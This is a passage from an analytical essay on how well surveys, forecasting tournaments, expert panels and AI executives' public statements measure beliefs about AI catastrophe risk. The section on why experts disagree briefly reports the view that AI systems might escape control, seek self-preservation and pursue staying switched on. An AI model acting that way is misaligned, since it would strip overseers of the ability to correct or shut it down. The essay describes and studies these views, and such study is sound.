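Rounding also makes it hard to count people on each side of a threshold. Grace and colleagues write in their text that between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction at "greater than 10%", but their chart gives the same shares for "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median answer to the control question was 10%, so at most half of those respondents can have answered above 10%. If *p\** is 10%, everyone who answered exactly 10% is on the border between two games.

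A median can also stay at a round number while opinion changes, which makes the measurement look more reliable than it is. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined why surveys that ask for probabilities often get a surprising number of 50% answers. They concluded that many people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than a probability of one half. Fewer people did so when the researchers gave them an explicit numerical scale, apparently because it reminded them that they were supposed to give a number.

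Even a few respondents who write 50% to mean "no idea" can distort an average. If one in ten does this and the rest average 10%, the mean is 14%. The median hardly changes, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

In experiments published in 2023, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found that people who were unsure of their own reasoning gave answers closer to an intermediate default, often fifty-fifty. They called this doubt "cognitive uncertainty". Suppose a researcher's reasoning points to a 4% risk, but the researcher only partly trusts it and gives 15% weight to a default of 50%. The answer is then 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 50% = 10.9%. The doubt has pushed the answer past a 10% threshold, and a reader could not tell this from the answer alone.

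This may have affected answers to another question in the AI Impacts survey, about how likely it was that AI doing most research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was the middle option, "about even chance", in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It might have stayed the same because respondents had a settled opinion, or because most of them couldn't answer the question and chose the middle option.

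The same difficulty arises in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event using a version of the first extinction question with ranges to choose from. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, so many may really have been that worried. Others may have ticked the middle box because they didn't know.

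### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that researchers' answers had a good deal to do with their other opinions, which one would not expect if they had invented the answers on the spot. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 responses (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

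Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. A person's view of the risk thus seems to follow from whether they see AI as a tool or an agent.

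The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. For example, 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard the term and knew no more. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the results table, where 37% knew at least a little about it.)

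Field infers that advocates of AI safety should explain these concepts better. But the survey can't show that knowing the concepts makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them. The sample is also small. All the average ratings for AI safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests they come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers Field contacted had been on the same Cambridge fellowship.

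*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction, guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

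In the threshold model, this is disagreement about *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, and not about *D*, how bad it would be. This gives some hope that new evidence could bring rivals' beliefs closer together. But Koçak and colleagues warn that people's public arguments may differ from their private reasoning.

The clusters also make a single figure for "AI researchers" misleading. Field cites estimates of 99% from Yampolskiy and effectively zero from LeCun. Their average, about 50%, matches neither estimate and is the same answer that someone with no idea might give.

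Survey results depend on who is asked as well as how the questions are worded. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a mean probability of 24% for an existential catastrophe if machines reached human level in most professions. The mean was 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Although the last two groups supplied only 29 and 26 answers, the fourfold difference between the highest and lowest means is large enough to take seriously.

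### The Delphi study of 2026

The newest large set of estimates comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others, which are anonymous. This should remove some of the disagreement that comes from misreading a question.

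The experts estimated that if organisations and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states, which is the race itself. With practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

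These numbers look much more alarming than the AI Impacts medians, but a catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual US GDP. A government might accept a 20% chance of that in exchange for winning the race, but not a 20% chance of extinction. The Delphi figures therefore can't replace *p* in a race model unless the modeller also uses the study's much milder definition of catastrophe.

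Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. Experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to count, or imagined different routes to the same disaster. The harms in the definition may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as averages of what the panel believed, not as tested frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could push individual risks above or below 10%.

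### Whether there is a number to measure

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Neither method works for extinction from AI, which has no past cases and no accepted theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events of this kind.

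This objection is about the accuracy of the estimates, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what a government will do. But the wording effects support the more damaging objection that many people have no definite belief about the matter until someone asks. The question then helps create their answer, and a different question would have produced a different one. On this view, an official who answered 5% had no definite belief beforehand for the survey to measure.

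The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories of imprecise probability, in which a person's opinion can be a range of probabilities with no best guess inside it. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that a range is the rational response to thin evidence, because a single number would imply more knowledge than the person has.

Suppose a minister's opinion about the risk of catastrophe is a range from 2% to 20%, and *p\** is 10%. Racing looks better at the lower end of the range and holding back at the upper end. The minister's beliefs and values don't settle which is better, so there is no fact about whether the minister is in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. More interviews would not help, because the analyst already knows the minister's whole opinion. The minister's choice might depend on something incidental, such as who spoke last at a meeting.

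This objection seems right about some people and some thresholds, but the numbers are still of some use. A range from 2% to 20% excludes 0.01% and 60%, and if *p\** lies outside that range, we can tell which game the minister is in.

Field's clusters are also hard to explain if respondents made up their answers. Those who said that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to say that people can simply switch off a dangerous system, which is a sensible reason to be less worried. These opinions may be too vague to support a choice between 5% and 10%, but they seem definite enough to show who is worried and who isn't.

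AI Impacts defends the surveys on more practical grounds. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and even very rough numbers are enough to refute that. Governments also have to guess, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on some view of its benefits and harms. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It recommends treating the survey answers as rough estimates and not acting on the exact figures.

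Some evidence suggests that people who worry about AI can forecast its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. However, a forecaster can predict test scores a year ahead by extending recent trends, and there is no such trend for extinction. The result makes it harder to dismiss these people as ignorant about AI, but does little to confirm their estimates of the risk.

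A better check on the surveys would be to compare respondents' stated probabilities with what they want to happen. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, if every project changed speed equally. Although the median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5%, 38% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower. Those who preferred faster progress may have expected large benefits or doubted that delay would make AI safer. Or their estimates of extinction risk may have had little influence on how they thought about AI.

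### From researchers to governments

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would not show what governments believe. The Harvard audience's median estimate was about ten times the AI researchers' median, even though both groups answered almost the same question. Different answer formats and two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but one educated group's estimate clearly can't be used to infer what another believes.

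The regional results also don't show what the Chinese and US governments believe. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and a researcher who studied in Shanghai may now work in California.

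Many researchers don't expect others to see the dangers of AI as they do. When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents may be wrong about what other people believe, but their answers give little support to the assumption that officials and researchers think alike.

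Researchers' estimates can influence a government if its leaders hear and trust them. During the Second World War, the fears of scientists like Urey and Compton reached the White House through Vannevar Bush. An analyst using a survey of AI researchers to estimate a government's beliefs would need to know which researchers it consults and what they tell it, because the opinions of the two or three who brief the president matter more than the average answer of the 2,778 authors surveyed.

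Officials who accept the researchers' figure may still act on it differently, since Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers with identical forecasts can reach different conclusions if their goals, constraints and attitudes to risk differ. They advise governments to use forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one number. A government that followed this advice might prepare for both a safe victory and a catastrophe without deciding how likely either was. Surveys of national security professionals cover people closer to these decisions, though most of them don't make the decisions either.

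## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

AI Impacts offered the researchers in its survey $50 each, regardless of how carefully they answered. Forecasting researchers try to encourage more careful answers by making payment depend on accuracy. This works for events that can be checked within a year or two. For an AI catastrophe, they have had to reward something other than accuracy, and the best-known method measures what forecasters believe about one another as much as what they believe about AI.

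### Paying for an honest number

Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what actually happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose the payment is $100 times that probability. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance, and says so, expects 0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $90 = $82. The same forecaster would expect $90 by saying 0%.

The quadratic scoring rule removes the temptation by squaring the error. A forecaster who reports a probability *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. The table shows what a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would receive if the organiser paid $100 times the score.

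| Reported probability | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $90.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $90.75 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $91.00 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $87.00 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75.00 |

Reporting 10% beats reporting 30% by $4, and no other answer does better than 10%. More generally, if a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is honest. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the same rule reversed so that lower scores are better.

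The table also shows that a forecaster who believes 10% but reports 5% gives up only 25 cents out of $91, yet in the race models that difference can determine which game a government is in. Other proper rules penalize errors in small probabilities more heavily. The quadratic rule penalizes reporting 5% instead of 1% as much as reporting 54% instead of 50%. The logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes the first error almost eight times as heavily as the second. But a forecaster who reports 0% and turns out to be wrong has an infinite loss under this rule. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) counts the choice of rule among ten challenges for such forecasts, because a rule has to encourage fine distinctions between very small probabilities.

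No rule of this kind works for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Forecasters can collect only the payment for extinction not happening, which is highest for a forecast of 0%. Someone who believes extinction has a 10% chance expects 0.9 × $99 = $89.10 from answering honestly and $90 from answering 0%. Someone who believes it has a 90% chance expects $1.90 from answering honestly and $10 from answering 0%. A rule that is proper for ordinary events therefore pays everybody to report 0% for extinction, and the most worried people gain the most proportionally.

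A sceptic could instead pay a worried person now and get the money back with interest if the world survives. But the price they agreed on would depend on how much each wants cash today and whether the sceptic trusts the other to repay it. Catastrophes that leave survivors raise a milder version of the problem, because a forecaster has little reason to work hard for a payment due in 2100, in money that may by then be worthless.

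### Honest rules and dishonest answers

Even where someone can collect the money, a proper scoring rule may not produce honest answers. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a version of the quadratic rule in which the score is a chance of winning $8, so that a dislike of risk shouldn't affect the best answer. They picked one of two urns at random, told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that it was the red one, and then asked them for that probability, so the students only had to repeat the number.

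Students who could see how each answer would change their chances of winning got 41.5% of answers wrong, by an average of 17 percentage points. When the true probability was not 50%, they got more than half wrong, and their wrong answers tended to lie between the truth and 50%. Students who saw no figures and were told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning got 21.7% wrong, and their answers did not lean towards 50%. A third group, who had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, got 32.5% wrong.

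The likely reason is that an answer nearer the middle greatly improves the chance of winning if the unlikely event happens and only slightly reduces it otherwise. A student who believes 1% and reports it has about a 2% chance of the prize if the event happens. Reporting 11% instead raises this to 21%, while the chance of winning if the event doesn't happen falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. Given the student's belief, misreporting lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point. Some students explained afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the $8 whatever happened.

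In a race model where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold *p\** is 10%. A government official who believed the risk was 1% but reported 11% would therefore be classified as playing a Stag Hunt instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma, despite being no more worried. The students were guessing about urns for $8, and a professional forecaster might be less tempted to misreport. But paying people evidently doesn't guarantee valid answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares several such payment rules with simply asking people online. According to its summary, the more complex methods don't always give better data. Someone interviewing officials should say that honest answers are best and leave out the table of payments.

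### Predicting the other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a payment that doesn't depend on the event at all:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. Each forecaster studies the question and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organiser compares each prediction with the other team's actual median and pays more for a smaller squared distance between them.

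The forecasters get their results within days, even if the question is about the year 2100. They should also report what they really think, provided they expect the other team to do careful work. If they think careful people will find the truth, their best guess of the other team's answer is their own best guess of the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

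Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can have more than one Schelling point. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too. The argument also assumes that people who do serious work on a question arrive at the same answer. That is plausible for pandemic deaths but much less so for AI, where Yampolskiy and LeCun have both thought hard and their estimates are nearly 100 percentage points apart.

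The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes on accuracy. A second competed on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. A control group knew that their forecasts would not be scored. The first two groups were about equally accurate on their central forecasts (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both beat the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which also accounted for how wide a range of outcomes people expected, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored on accuracy.

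This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But everyone in the experiment could look up last week's oil price and had good reason to expect the superforecasters to do the same. On a question with no such reference point, the method rewards guessing the consensus. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expects the other team's median to be 1%. The forecaster scores best by reporting 1%, so the organiser never learns about the 10% estimate.

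Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that nobody should expect a team of proven forecasters to be biased. They make a similar argument about facts that only one forecaster knows. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. This argument works for an obscure newspaper article, but not for an engineer who has watched an unreleased AI system misbehave, because the chance that any of the 50 opponents finds out is close to zero. Reciprocal scoring would reward that engineer for ignoring the most relevant evidence anyone has.

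Unlike ordinary scoring, the method can be used for things that may never happen. Four of the inputs in Aldana's model concern an AI agreement that doesn't exist. Comparing forecasters' estimates of the chance of disaster with and without such an agreement might not show its effect, because governments are probably more likely to sign when AI looks dangerous. A forecaster could give a higher risk with the agreement than without it while believing that the agreement would help. Karger and colleagues noticed the same problem with mask mandates, which governments impose when an epidemic is bad. They avoided it by asking forecasters to imagine that the policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. Another team can forecast that outcome even though no one will ever observe it.

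Sometimes an analyst wants to measure second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs. For example, American officials could predict how Chinese officials would answer a question about AI risk, and the organiser could immediately check the predictions against the Chinese answers. But the Chinese officials would have to answer honestly, and no payment from a foreign researcher is likely to ensure that.

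An analyst can't infer both what a forecaster believes and what the forecaster thinks others believe from the same number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend "shadowing", asking forecasters both for their own forecast and for their prediction of the other team's. They also advise treating scores for predicting other people as imperfect substitutes for scores on real events.

### The tournament of 2022

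Karger and several of the same colleagues tried this on existential risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The forecasters worked in four stages, at first alone and later in teams. The institute paid bonuses for accurate predictions of other people's forecasts and for written arguments that persuaded others. Williams, who co-wrote the institute's summary on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, but another of the institute's summaries gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

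The next table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows on AI, the experts are AI specialists.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | about 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

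AI was the subject on which the two groups differed most in percentage points, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The experts' figure for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, *p\** is 1%, and a government that adopted the experts' figure would be in a Stag Hunt while one that adopted the superforecasters' figure would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. (Strictly, the model needs the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, which must be higher for anyone who doubts that it will arrive by 2100.)

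Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Practical problems may partly explain this. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of over a week for a reply. Participants might have changed their views more if they had talked face to face.

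Still, the result fits poorly with models in which rivals disagree only because they have seen different evidence, as Harsanyi usually assumed. The two groups had months to exchange evidence and were still far apart. Presumably they began with different ideas about how likely global catastrophes are in general, or how much weight to give to an argument that nobody can test. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so their estimates may partly reflect a general outlook. If so, giving the Chinese and American governments the same evidence may not bring their estimates together.

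The participants' stubbornness also suggests that their beliefs were fairly settled, since four months of argument would probably have shifted numbers made up on the spot. But people willing to spend a summer defending their estimates are not typical. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nobody tested whether the "1 in X" format would have sharply lowered the participants' estimates, as it did for the college graduates the institute surveyed at the same time.

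The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may reflect superforecasters' familiarity with each other, though supporters of reciprocal scoring might take it as a sign that the low estimates are better. Superforecasters have often worked together, and knowing how the others think would help them predict a sceptical group's answers even if the group were wrong to be sceptical.

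### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' forecasts on those questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
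|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The average is 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, so the experts were closer. Both groups underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts in each field seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

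These results do not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, although the institute had hoped they would. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had no significant correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The typical participant also did worse than a formula that assumed no change, and the median forecast, though much better than most individuals, did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

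The superforecasters were very surprised by the progress of AI, which is a reason to raise their low estimate of AI risk if they thought AI would be safe only because it would progress slowly. Forecasters who thought AI would be easy to control at any speed have no reason to change their estimates because of its results at the Mathematical Olympiad. Distinguishing between these views requires separate risk estimates for fast and slow progress, which the institute has since asked for.

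### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed them in waves since the summer of 2025. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about catastrophes in which AI directly kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

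| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the estimate is five times as high for 2050 or 2100 and about twelve times as high for 2030. The forecasters' main reason was that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. As with the treaty and the mask mandates, speed alone may not explain the difference between the columns, because a panellist might expect a world with fast AI progress to be more reckless in other ways too.

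In a race model, two governments could therefore agree completely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still be in different games. If *p\** is 5% and both accept the panel's figures for 2100, a government that expects slow progress is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and one that expects rapid progress is in a Stag Hunt. A government that thinks the two are equally likely would put the risk at 6%, just above *p\**. So an analyst who asks an official about "the risk from AI" will learn little without also asking what sort of AI the official has in mind.

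The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters thought this disaster more likely than the experts did, so they are probably not simply complacent about AI. They may doubt that accidents would grow into something that kills hundreds of millions of people.

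The panel is less informative about the actors in a race. It had covered security and geopolitics in an earlier wave, and in Wave 9 the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union, but not China, would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. The institute decided that this didn't count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who expected the government to become alarmed that summer would have been right but received no credit for it.

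The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can test the reliability of their answers, which one-off surveys can't do. In the spring of 2026 it repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. That is a generous margin, since one level separates electricity from agriculture. The average rose by 0.2 levels among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. Some of the movement must reflect news about AI in the nine months between the two forecasts, but two answers from each person aren't enough to separate real changes of mind from noise.

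### A question about the panel, misread as a question about AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for 2030. Whether progress has been "rapid" is a matter of opinion, so to get a question that could be scored, the survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The panel's first report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, a mistake that anyone measuring second-order beliefs could make. The experts had estimated the rapid scenario's share of the panel's votes, not its probability.

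People who disagree about how likely rapid progress is can forecast the same share of panel votes for it, so a forecast share is not the probability they give to rapid progress. Someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks 23% of the panel will say it was, should answer 23%. So should someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects 92% of the panel to recognise it if it comes and nobody to report it if it doesn't, since 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23.

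Even the second person's answer depends on the scoring. The institute scores these answers by squared distance, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes. If it used plain distance, the best answer would be the median outcome, which for the second person is 0%, because there is a 75% chance that nobody votes for "rapid".

Few panellists are likely to have worked all this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster later said they had read the question as simply asking for a probability, and others probably did the same. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of answers to different questions. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now describes 23% as the average expert's estimate of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario. That accurately describes what the institute asked, but it doesn't show how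 each respondent understood the question.

The institute said it needed a question with a checkable answer, and that it trusts the panel's collective verdict more than that of any one member, who might insist in 2030 that progress was rapid whatever had happened. Karger, a co-author of the report, added that the problem had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. These are fair points, but the shadowing that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had recommended three years before is a better solution. Panellists could have given both their own probability of rapid progress, which can't be scored, and a scorable prediction of the panel's vote.

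In the eighth wave, the institute used a question that is easier to interpret but has a little of the same problem. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. This is a probability, but of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI itself. A panellist who gives AGI an 85% chance might answer 80% to allow for colleagues who refuse to recognise it. Yet in its heading for the result, the institute wrote that most experts expect AGI before 2100, without mentioning the panel's agreement. The two probabilities are probably close here, because a majority is unlikely to be wrong for decades about something so conspicuous.

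### How well researchers know their colleagues

Asking people to guess other people's answers can also show how accurate their second-order beliefs are, if the researcher has the real answers. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers in May 2024 when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. They also asked the researchers to guess their group's median answer.

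The researchers tended to guess that their colleagues expected such systems sooner than the colleagues did. A sample of 825 American adults made the same kind of mistake about the public. People may hear most from those who make bold predictions and assume they are typical. A government could misjudge a rival's beliefs in the same way if it relied on the rival's most quotable officials, and it would have far less contact with the rival than AI researchers have with one another.

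The topic is unusual, and few researchers will have heard many colleagues give a date, so errors about more familiar risks might be smaller. The error also depended on the form of the question. Half of the questions fixed a date and asked for the probability that such a system would exist by then. The other half fixed a probability and asked for the year, and the researchers guessed their colleagues' median accurately on those.

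## What AI company leaders and staff say the odds are

The people who run AI companies are actors in the race, so their beliefs are more useful in a race model than a forecasting panel's. Several have given odds in public. But nobody scores their answers for accuracy, and what they say can affect their company's funding, its staffing and how governments treat it.

### The public figures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in Washington in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse. In a 2023 podcast he had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

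Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has put the risk of AI ending humanity as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that the risk was about 10% or 20%.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have refused to give a number. Hassabis said in July 2025 that a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Altman has said that it is "not zero". Someone could use any of these phrases whether they believed the risk was 2% or 30%.

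The most widely discussed figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

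| Speaker and date | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | None given | About 10% or 20% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

### Similar numbers for different events

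These figures are roughly similar, but each is an estimate of something different. One person could believe that AI has an 11% chance of killing everyone within ten years, an 18% chance of ever doing so, and a 25% chance of going very badly in some way, and so could give Hubinger's answer, Musk's or Amodei's, depending on the question. Two people who both say 10% disagree sharply if one means this decade and the other means ever.

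Journalists often lose these distinctions. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's figure as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than either event he described. An earlier article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), calls Hubinger's figure close to the 10% that AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave for losing control of AI. But that survey question had no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

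The figures also mix beliefs about the technology with beliefs about what people will do with it. When CNN asked Amodei about the odds in September 2026, he said he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, and now preferred to talk about paths. On the right path the chance of disaster was very low, and on the wrong one it could be higher than 10%, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*

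Suppose he puts the risk at 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. An overall figure of 25% then implies that he sees about a 61% chance of the wrong path. If he becomes more hopeful that companies will cooperate and lowers that chance to 21%, his overall figure falls to 10%, even though his estimate of the risk on each path hasn't changed. In the CNN interview he also called the overall chance of things going wrong "not all that high". He may have lowered his estimate since 2025, or he may think 25% isn't all that high.

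A race model needs the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence. To get that from Hubinger's figure, an analyst would have to know how likely he thinks superintelligence is within ten years. Assuming he sees no danger without it, his "over 10%" becomes over 12.5% if he thinks superintelligence is 80% likely in that time, and over 25% if he thinks it is 40% likely.

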